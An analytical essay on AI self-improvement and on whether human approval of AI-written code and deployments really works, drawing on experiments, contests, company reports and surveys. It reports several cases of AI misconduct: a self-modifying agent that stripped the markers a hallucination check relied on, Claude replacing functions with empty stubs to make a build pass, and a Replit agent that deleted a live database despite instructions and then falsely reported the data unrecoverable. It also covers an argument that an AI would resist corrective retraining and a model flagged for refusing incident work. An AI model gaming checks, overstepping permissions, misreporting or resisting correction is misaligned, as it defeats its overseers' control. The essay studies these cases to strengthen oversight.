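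The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act will outperform systems which advise, partly because waiting for people takes time. He also argued that an AI learns better when it can act, since it can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and where to use its computing power. If A may act, it can run a thousand variants of B overnight and study the failures, instead of relying on the experiments that people thought of and had time to set up.

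Gwern is probably right about the speed, and the idle sessions that Pistillo and colleagues cite support this. But this too is an argument from competition. It shows why companies would want to add the arrows, but not that the work requires them. A company could let A freely test a thousand variants in a sandbox and still have a person decide which version of B to deploy.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could improve very quickly without any single agent rewriting its own code. AI development is a collection of tasks, such as proposing designs, preparing data, training models and testing the results. Separate AI services could do each task, and the better AI they produced could be used to improve the services.

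Drexler's separate services are a good answer to the question of whether an AI must be able to change its own code. But if every service can install its product in the next one without approval, the services form a loop, and people have no more say than they would over one self-modifying agent. Separation does let people choose where to require human approval. One approval is enough to break a loop of five services, and a company could put it where changes are rare and easy to test. A single agent that edits its own files may have no such place.

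### The Darwin Gödel Machine

For a long time, AI that could change its own code existed only in theory. The classic design was the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first described in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that this machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change increases its expected utility, the average value of the results by its own measure. Realistic systems can't produce such proofs. For example, a new testing tool may help an agent with one model and confuse the same agent with another, and nobody can derive this in advance.

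Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and a crude tool for editing files, and put it in an archive. The program then repeated a loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance, and having many working offspring lowers it, but no agent's chance is zero.
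2. The parent studies the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents get a longer test.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights never changed, so all the gains came from changes to the scaffold, such as more precise editing and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

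Some of the apparent gain on Polyglot came from luck or from fitting particular tasks, which is to be expected when one picks the best of many versions by score. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%, but the final score on the full set was 30.7%. That is still double the starting score. The SWE-bench agent also did well with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not been developed on, solving 59.5% of the tasks compared with 19% for the original scaffold.

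An agent that failed four tasks out of five could still improve itself, and the sceptics of the early 2010s would have reason to be surprised. It mattered that the improver improved too, since the gains tapered off quickly when Zhang and colleagues kept the first agent as the permanent improver. But the agent had help that the sceptics had not considered. The archive, the choice of parents and the scoring were outside the code it could edit, so a version that broke itself did no lasting damage. In a comparison run without the archive, one bad change made later progress harder.

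However, the experiment doesn't show that self-modification is necessary. Its best agent on SWE-bench was only about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, among those whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. Nothing was urgent, either, so a person could have reviewed all 80 versions during the two weeks, at about six a day.

### A variant that defeated a check

Zhang and colleagues also used the loop on a different problem. In very long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out results of tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the model imitated such a record in its own text, it would copy the markers too, and a checking program would find them there.

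After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, such as removing invented results from the text. Another had scored a perfect 2 after two changes. It had removed the markers from the record, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checking program found nothing even though the invented results were still there.

The loop rewards high scores, and removing the markers produced one, so the agent need not have wanted to deceive anybody. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they didn't. But the check relied on markers in the agent's own code, so the agent could defeat it without write access to the checking program. This is a small example of premise 4. Going by the scores alone, people would have chosen the cheating agent over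 the honest one. They found the cheat because they read the changes and because the archive recorded which agent had made each one.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Judging by their own experience, that part would also have to include the evidence the evaluation depends on.

### Later systems

Some newer systems can edit more of their own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on improvements in an agent's programming also making it better at changing itself, which may not hold for other kinds of work. *Hyperagents* (2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes in one program, all of which the system can edit. This lets the system change how it proposes and applies later changes. An oversight rule that relies on a fixed procedure for making changes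 is less effective for such a system.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that change while they are running. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which alters a program's code in memory as the program runs. Live-SWE-Agent develops its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while solving a software problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version before admitting it to the archive, and a person could intervene at that point. There is no such natural pause when an agent writes and uses a tool within the same task. That may be fine for a small tool in a sandbox if the tool is deleted when the task ends. If the agent keeps the tool for later tasks, the change deserves the same review as any other.

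### An AI that would rather stay as it is

Everything so far assumes that an AI with the power to improve itself would use it. The law professor Peter Salib disputes this. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear a more capable successor. (He notes that words like "fear" can be metaphors here. It is enough that the AI acts as if it had goals.)

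Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and considers creating a better version of itself. It could give the successor the same official goal, but training doesn't reliably produce the goal the trainer specified. Salib cites an AI that was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. In the same way, the first paper-clip AI might have come to value bending metal, and its successor might come to value casting it. The successor would make more paper clips but would still be a disaster from the first AI's point of view.

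Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, improving AI is harder, and aligning the improved AI is hardest. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that AI ability will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say."

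AIs may not have much say in whether they are improved. Salib notes that people could keep improving AI directly, and he excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals from his argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine is probably such a system, so the fact that it rewrites itself is poor evidence against his argument. Its weights were also frozen, so there was little risk that a successor would have different goals.

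Salib doesn't discuss repair alone, and his argument hardly applies to repairs in the scaffold. Replacing a faulty library doesn't create a more capable rival, and it leaves the weights, which hold the learned goals, unchanged. The closest case he considers is an AI that moves to faster hardware, which he calls a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement. His premises even favour repair, since they include the claim that an AI with almost any goal has reason to keep itself working, and an AI that has stopped running can't pursue its goal.

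Retraining is different because it could change what the AI values, even when it is meant to fix one small fault. So the AI in Salib's argument would have reason to maintain its scaffold but avoid any change to its weights, including corrections that people wanted.

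## What AI systems patch, deploy and maintain today

AI systems can now write a security patch in under an hour, and in May 2026 they rewrote a large program in eleven days. In nearly all well-documented cases, a person still decided whether to merge or release the result, so AI systems do a lot of useful work without full delegation. There is plenty of evidence about AI systems that propose changes, less about systems that merge them, and very little about systems that deploy changes or maintain a service for months without approval. Much of this evidence comes from the companies that make the AI.

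### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest in automatic patching so far is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Out of 42 teams, seven reached the final. The organisers took real open-source projects, planted flaws modelled on old ones, and sent the projects to the teams' systems over about 143 hours. Some tasks imitated a new release and required a search of the whole program. Others imitated a newly merged change. For each flaw, a system would typically:

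1. find an input that sets the flaw off, usually by crashing the program;
2. write a patch;
3. rebuild the program and check that the input no longer crashes it;
4. run the project's own tests and submit the patch.

Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models, and nobody could touch the systems while they ran.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven AI systems found a combined 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. A flaw counts as patched if any of the seven systems patched it.

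The published success rates differ because DARPA changed its count of the planted flaws. The programme manager, Andrew Carney, used a count of 70 in his slides for the prize-giving, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The organisers later reviewed the count and reduced it to 63, and DARPA corrected its announcement. The corrected text still wrongly describes 68% as the share of the identified flaws that the systems patched, when it is the share of all 63 planted flaws.

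| | Of 70 planted flaws | Of 63 planted flaws | Of the 54 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found (54) | 77% | 86% | |
| Patched (43) | 61% | 68% | 80% |

Carney's slides define the contest's best-known cost figure, $152 per task, as the cost of one success of any kind, including finding a flaw or correctly judging somebody else's report, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total and patched 54 flaws, 43 of them planted and 11 real. That is roughly $6,600 per patched flaw, which overstates what one system would cost because seven teams were paying to do the same work, but it is probably a better estimate than $152.

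### What the contest left out

Nobody installed the patches on a live service. The organisers tested each patch against every crashing input that any team had found, and also tested the program's normal functions. The systems never had to release a change in stages, notice that orders had stopped arriving, or roll anything back. They were fully autonomous but had authority only to propose changes.

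The scoring was also more forgiving than a live service would be. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the final based on the teams' code and the organisers' data, reports that the organisers multiplied a team's score on each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its score. A patch that fixed the flaw but broke the program's normal functions didn't count against accuracy, because the organisers reasoned that a project's own tests would catch the problem. The company Theori came third even though only 31.7% of its patches counted as accurate. Some of the rest were probably duplicates, but a pharmacy chain could not install patches from such a system without reviewing them.

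Tests miss some bad patches too. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, along with the inputs that caused the crashes. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but two people who read them found that 20 were wrong. A second agent did slightly worse, with 26 wrong out of 57. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting how many times it could run, without fixing the cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. The best teams in the contest already did better, with about 80% accuracy or more.

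The repair systems also broke down. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final, and another crashed after producing over 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. One team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system reliably applying standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

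The rules prevented people from restarting the broken systems, which couldn't repair themselves. A company would let an engineer restart one, so there is a small practical reason to keep people who know how the repair system works.

### CodeMender

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes DeepMind's statement that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The projects' maintainers then had to decide whether to accept it.

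CodeMender has since become part of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that looks for bugs in open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs. In July, Kilian and Ingram of Google announced in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that CodeMender would start writing patches for the flaws OSS-Fuzz finds. For now it patches only memory errors in C and C++ programs. CodeMender looks for the cause of a crash, writes a patch, tests it in isolation and attaches it to the private report that the maintainers receive. Projects can opt out, and Google withholds patches from those that restrict AI-written code.

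Google's engineers still read each patch before it goes out, but Kilian and Ingram call this "a temporary measure" for the test period. After that, the maintainer will be the only person who has to approve the patch. This may be enough for a well-staffed project, but a tired volunteer could be tempted to accept a patch with Google's name on it without reading it closely. The backlog from Project Glasswing suggests that many maintainers already have too much to read.

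### The Bun port

Reviewing a patch of a few lines is manageable, but reviewing the port of Bun from one programming language to another was not. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and they kept having to fix memory bugs. Rust prevents many of these bugs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines in eleven days.

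Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two more looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At peak, about 64 copies were working at once. The translated code produced some 16,000 errors when first built. Claude worked through these in the same way, then through the failures in Bun's test suite. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

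He spent most of the eleven days watching the process and correcting the instructions. Early on, some copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he told Claude to get the code to build, it replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the replacements stopped within hours.

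Two AI reviewers read every line of the port before it entered the working copy. Sumner checked that they were catching discrepancies and, by his account, read "a lot of the code" himself. But the finished change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them all in eleven days would have meant reading 64 lines a minute, day and night. Sumner merged the change after Bun's full test suite had passed on every platform and he had checked that the tests were really running. His was the one human approval for the whole change, and he was mostly approving the process that had produced the code.

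The result seems to be good. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, and 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which his team has fixed. One regression came from a line that both checked a result and did necessary work. Rust removes such checks from the finished product, so the work was removed too, although the developers' test version still ran correctly. Another regression left a limit about 30 times lower than before, and real projects hit it. Two AI reviewers and a test suite with over a million individual checks missed these errors.

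A port is also unusually well suited to an AI. The old program shows what the new one should do in every case, and Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. But if the pharmacy's insurer changes its interface, the AI has no old program that handles the new format correctly.

Sumner works for Anthropic, and these are his own figures. His report that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and that "barely anyone noticed", has some outside support. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than that of any official release. Anthropic therefore seems to have put the port into live use about a month after the merge, before its general release.

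Claude Code is also part of Claude's own scaffold, so the AI was rewriting software that it runs on. Unlike the versions in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the new code went live only after a person merged it. That one decision kept the AI from changing and redeploying its own software without human approval, even though nobody had approved the thousands of smaller changes separately.

### Who reviews the code at Anthropic

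Anthropic now produces most of its code in a similar way to the Bun port. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines the company was merging into production as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

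Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing the work, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude decided what to merge. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the changes a person read closely. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

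As a rough calculation, suppose an engineer in 2024 spent four hours a day writing code and one hour reviewing it. If Claude now writes all the code, the engineer can spend all five hours on review, but there is eight times as much code, so each line gets five-eighths of the attention it used to get. The engineer also no longer knows the code from having written it. Engineers who spend part of the day directing Claude have even less time for review.

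### Bounded autonomy in release pipelines

After a merge, the next decision is when to deploy the change. Barnes and colleagues use the term "bounded autonomy" for the usual arrangement in build and release pipelines, where an agent can choose its own steps within a limited set of actions but a person or a fixed rule must approve the result. Repairnator, for example, leaves its pull requests for people to judge. GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google all sell agents for this kind of work, and all four leave the authority to merge with people.

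The safety in these arrangements comes almost entirely from the pipeline. None of the systems that Barnes and colleagues looked at had a formal proof of how its agent would behave, or safety limits that would hold without the surrounding permissions and review gates. An operator who removes a gate therefore can't count on the agent itself to provide the same protection. Barnes and colleagues also warn that someone could steer an agent's repairs by planting misleading text in the logs it reads.

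Permission to merge is also permission to deploy when a pipeline automatically deploys every merged change. A company with such a pipeline might let an agent merge small fixes to save reviewers' time, then find that the agent can deploy them too. It could avoid this by limiting the agent to certain files or requiring a separate approval before release. Barnes and colleagues relied partly on the vendors' public documents, so their survey could easily miss a company that has dropped such approvals internally.

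Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude "shipped" over 800 fixes that made one class of errors in the company's service a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Anthropic doesn't report whether the engineer approved each fix or only the general plan, so it is unclear whether Claude deployed the fixes itself or only proposed them.

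The other example is an emergency in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days of work. A person chose the problem and decided what Claude could access, but presumably didn't approve each experiment. This is probably the most useful kind of delegation on a live system at present, because it is brief and someone is paying attention.

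### Keeping a service running

Looking after a service for months is harder than solving one emergency, and researchers have only recently begun to test it properly. Many earlier tests of site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services running, gave an agent a fixed recording of a failure and asked for the cause. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) instead runs real open-source applications on temporary groups of machines, keeps them busy with simulated traffic and then breaks something. An attempt at one of its 20 tasks takes 68 steps on average. The results flag at least one model for "cyber refusals", apparently cases where it declined because the work looked like hacking. An operator without engineers would have a serious problem if its agent refused to work during an outage.

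Each of those tasks starts with a fresh incident. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), the agent instead operates one system continuously, and a new fault can arrive while it is still dealing with the last. Some faults are defective new versions of the software that come through the build pipeline. This setup is much closer to the pharmacy's situation, where three problems arose within a month. A careless repair can also make the next problem worse, which a test with separate incidents can't detect.

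Small error rates matter more when an agent makes many changes. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its changes right and makes 40 a day, as the pharmacy's agent does once the chain has grown. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one day in three will include a bad change. At 99.9%, that falls to about one day in 25. An operator could accept either rate if monitoring caught each bad change quickly and a rollback undid it.

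Some failures, however, don't set off an alarm. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) classifies these silent failures in an agent system in live use, based on 22 incidents. To guard against them, the system's developer built up a list of 90 conditions that must always hold, with 827 automatic checks that themselves need maintenance. Claude helped with this upkeep while the developer remained in charge.

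A bad change can also destroy something that rolling back the code won't restore. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. Although he had told it to make no more changes without permission, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data couldn't be recovered, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

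Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and promised to separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction hadn't limited what the agent could do. With separate databases and no write access to the live one, the same mistake would have deleted only test data. The agent's false report is at least as worrying as the deletion, because a less persistent user might have believed it and given up on a working backup.

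## What human approval of AI-written changes can catch

A person can click "approve" in a second without examining a change. Requiring a person to approve each patch an AI writes, a common reply to premise 3, therefore doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. A person approved the result in most of the cases so far, including the million lines of the Bun port.

Approval does its job if it would stop a bad change. That takes four conditions:

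1. The approver has time to examine the change.
2. The approver understands what it does.
3. The approver is free to refuse it.
4. The approver has evidence about it that doesn't come only from the AI.

Suppose the "quantity" field in the pharmacy chain's insurer's new format counts packs instead of tablets, and the agent overlooks the change. After the agent's patch, the insurer accepts requests again, but the chain now requests payment for 30 packs when it means 30 tablets.

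The chain's three reviewers have plenty of time to check this patch if the chain makes three changes a month, but under three minutes if it makes 400 a day. To understand the patch, a reviewer also needs to know what the insurer means by "quantity", because the code looks fine to anyone who doesn't. The engineer may not be free to refuse the patch while the service is down, since she has the authority to reject it but no other patch to install. She would be freer to refuse if the shops could send requests by phone for a day.

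The engineer's evidence comes from the agent, which wrote the patch, the made-up requests used to test it, and the summary of the results. If the agent misread the field, its tests contain the same misreading and pass anyway. Asking the insurer what it would pay on one sample request would expose the error in minutes, but an engineer who didn't think to ask would probably approve the patch, even with a whole afternoon to review it.

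### How developers oversee agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. It describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched an agent run, and they talked most about the final review. They found it tiring because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others, so they felt they had to read everything again.

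They coped by taking shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the code, or took passing tests as proof that it was correct. In areas they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". That developer had time to review the code but probably didn't understand it well enough. Relying on the agent's plan, or on tests it wrote, fails the fourth condition.

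Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in summer 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. So the study is good evidence that these shortcuts exist, but it can't show how common they are or how many errors they let through.

Review may be laxer in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The opposite was true of changes people wrote without AI.

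### A company that doubled its output

The best figures on review under pressure come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The developers reached it in the tenth month.

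| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 after, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, close to what 1.5 times as many reviewers would produce at their old pace. Reviewers seem to have kept up that pace of careful reviewing, while most of the extra changes got a silent approval or no human review.

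Yet quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. If thinner review had let through many changes that broke things immediately, developers would have had to undo more of them, so the lower share of reverts is evidence that this didn't happen.

Reverts are weak evidence about other problems, because developers revert a change only if they notice the harm, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of writing a further fix. An undiscovered security hole won't lead to a revert, and the pharmacy's confusion of packs with tablets could last until somebody checked the accounts. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. A steady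 revert rate also means more problems in total when output grows. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, less than pull requests did, so each change was less likely to be a revert, but the company was undoing more changes each month.

The merge rate is even less informative. A lenient reviewer merges nearly everything, and so does a careful reviewer with excellent colleagues.

### Permission prompts

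Coding agents also ask for approval before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A better test of human approval is to plant a harmful command and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and partway through each tester's session the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, an AI classifier that blocks risky commands, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

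Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own code might well do better. But testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Low stakes can't easily explain that drop, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

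Combining human approval with the automatic check would have helped surprisingly little. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped six of those. If the two had made mistakes independently, people would have stopped about 16, so the commands the check missed were apparently also harder for people to catch.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because plans arrive less often and raise questions that users care about. But a user may reject a plan only because they wanted a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangers.

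Surveys suggest that careful people also approve actions without a close look. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of their agents' code often approve at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers in safety-critical work did so more often than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

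Approval requests can leave out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent take every action without asking them. In 31, the request displayed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even an approver who reads the request carefully can't tell what it will change.

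### Ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but operators need that skill only when something has gone badly wrong. In a reliable plant this rarely happens, so the skill fades from lack of use.

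People aren't good at watching automated systems either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in operator training. She also noted that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to do the work by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. Many of the engineers who now approve AI-written patches learned by writing code themselves, so today's approvals may be better than approvals in ten years.

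In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over accurate ones. Later changes will then be easier to approve, and approval will be a less reliable check on them.

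This is a position paper, and its evidence is indirect. It comes from essay writing, people's reports about themselves, and the interviews above, which Passi helped to analyse. The closest experiment is by Shen and Tamkin. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports their finding that developers learning a new programming library with AI became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. That shows people failing to gain a skill, whereas Bainbridge worried mainly about experts losing one. Both seem likely, but nobody appears to have followed experienced reviewers for long enough to say how fast their skills decline.

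Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step in a long plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to think adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Their remedies include breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. The most useful is probably the planted error, because it measures whether approval works. If the pharmacy chain slipped 20 known mistakes into the agent's patches each month and its engineers caught 15, it would know that they were missing about a quarter of mistakes of that kind. (Somebody would have to make sure the other five never went live.)

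Bodkin and colleagues would directly test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If a demanding audit were applied to people who work this way, it might stop a great deal of work.

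### Approval by somebody who can't read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) is based on two interviews with an operator who could not review code, and on six months of project records. She had no formal training in software engineering, but she used coding agents to build and run a platform that handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking for a healthcare practice.

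The operator approved each feature's design before the agents built it. Separate agents reviewed the code, and she then tried the result in staging, a private copy of the platform. Nothing went live until she approved it, and the agents had no access to the live data. This gave her control over anything she could see on a screen. If a scheduling page didn't work properly, she could reject it without knowing what caused the fault.

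But she couldn't tell by looking whether a backup would work. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that they had produced a usable backup. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 90 of 100 checks ran and all 90 passed, it would show 100%.

The worst incident began when a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform. Nobody seems to have approved each attempt, so this is a small case of the arrangement in premise 3. The agent's skill at writing code was irrelevant because the software had misdiagnosed the problem and had the authority to act on that diagnosis.

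The operator responded by distrusting her own tests. She had agents deliberately recreate a failure to confirm that the corresponding test would detect it. When the researchers compared her checks with four outside security references, they covered 69 of 84 items. But the evidence comes from one platform and one operator, who had helped design the process she was describing. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the platform was secure or that it had fewer defects than another would have had.

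### Tests, AI reviewers and proofs

Reading every change will become less practical as the number of AI agents grows. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 AI agents doing research would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could read about 100 million words. Much of the agents' output would be reasoning that no approver needs to see, but even if only 1% of it ended up in changes, that would be about 100 times as much text as those people could read.

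Automated tests are the easiest substitute for human review. They are good at catching changes that break something that used to work, and fatigue doesn't affect them as it does human reviewers. They miss whatever their author didn't think of. After the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, 20 of 53 patches passed every check but were wrong. If the agent that wrote the patch also wrote the tests, they miss the agent's misunderstandings too. Having a person write or at least read the tests restores some independence, and tests are often easier to judge than code. Perfect tests, which one developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study thought would remove any need to look at the code, would have to cover even the requirements that people haven't thought to write down.

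An AI reviewer can find mistakes that no test covers, because it reads the code itself. But it may miss the same mistakes as the author. On the healthcare platform, the models that built the software and the models that reviewed it came from the same family. For difficult decisions, the operator also consulted models from several companies. This should help, but the models may all misread the same ambiguous notice from an insurer.

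AI reviewers can also identify a defect and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, one model accepted 28 of the wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews had named the defect. A company that looked only at the verdict would merge all 28. It could hold back any change whose review mentions a fault, but that would create more work for people and more false alarms.

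Formal proof offers the most independent evidence. A small checking program can confirm a proof no matter who wrote it, so the agent can write both the patch and the proof without having to be trusted. The approver still has to understand the specification, which states exactly what the agent has proved. At the pharmacy, this might be "the service never sends the same order twice". A proof of that would rule out duplicate orders under the stated assumptions, but the service could still send a single mistaken order for 30 packs.

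A formal proof also can't rule out errors in the parts of a system it doesn't cover. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, by feeding them random programs. The errors they found in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, were in parts that the proof didn't cover. For a service that deals with insurers and wholesalers, most of what can go wrong is outside what a proof would cover.

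### Approving a class of changes

People can also approve certain kinds of change in advance, as the pharmacy chain did with certificate renewals. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks coding agents by what people still approve. At the lowest level, people approve each line the agent suggests. At the highest, the agent starts maintenance work by itself, and people approve only the policies that govern it and any exceptions.

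Exempting low-risk classes of changes from individual approval can make the remaining approvals much better. If 380 of the pharmacy's 400 daily changes belong to those classes, its three reviewers have 54 minutes for each of the other 20. But if 1% of the 380 are wrongly classed as low-risk, about four a day go live without the scrutiny they need. A new version of a library is usually routine, for example, but an attacker who has taken over the library can send out malicious code as an update.

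A fixed rule or a person should decide which changes need human approval, because an agent that classifies its own changes is in effect approving them. Even a crude rule, such as requiring human approval for anything that affects payments, would have sent the insurer patch to an engineer, who might have asked what "quantity" meant.

### Staged deployment and the CrowdStrike failure

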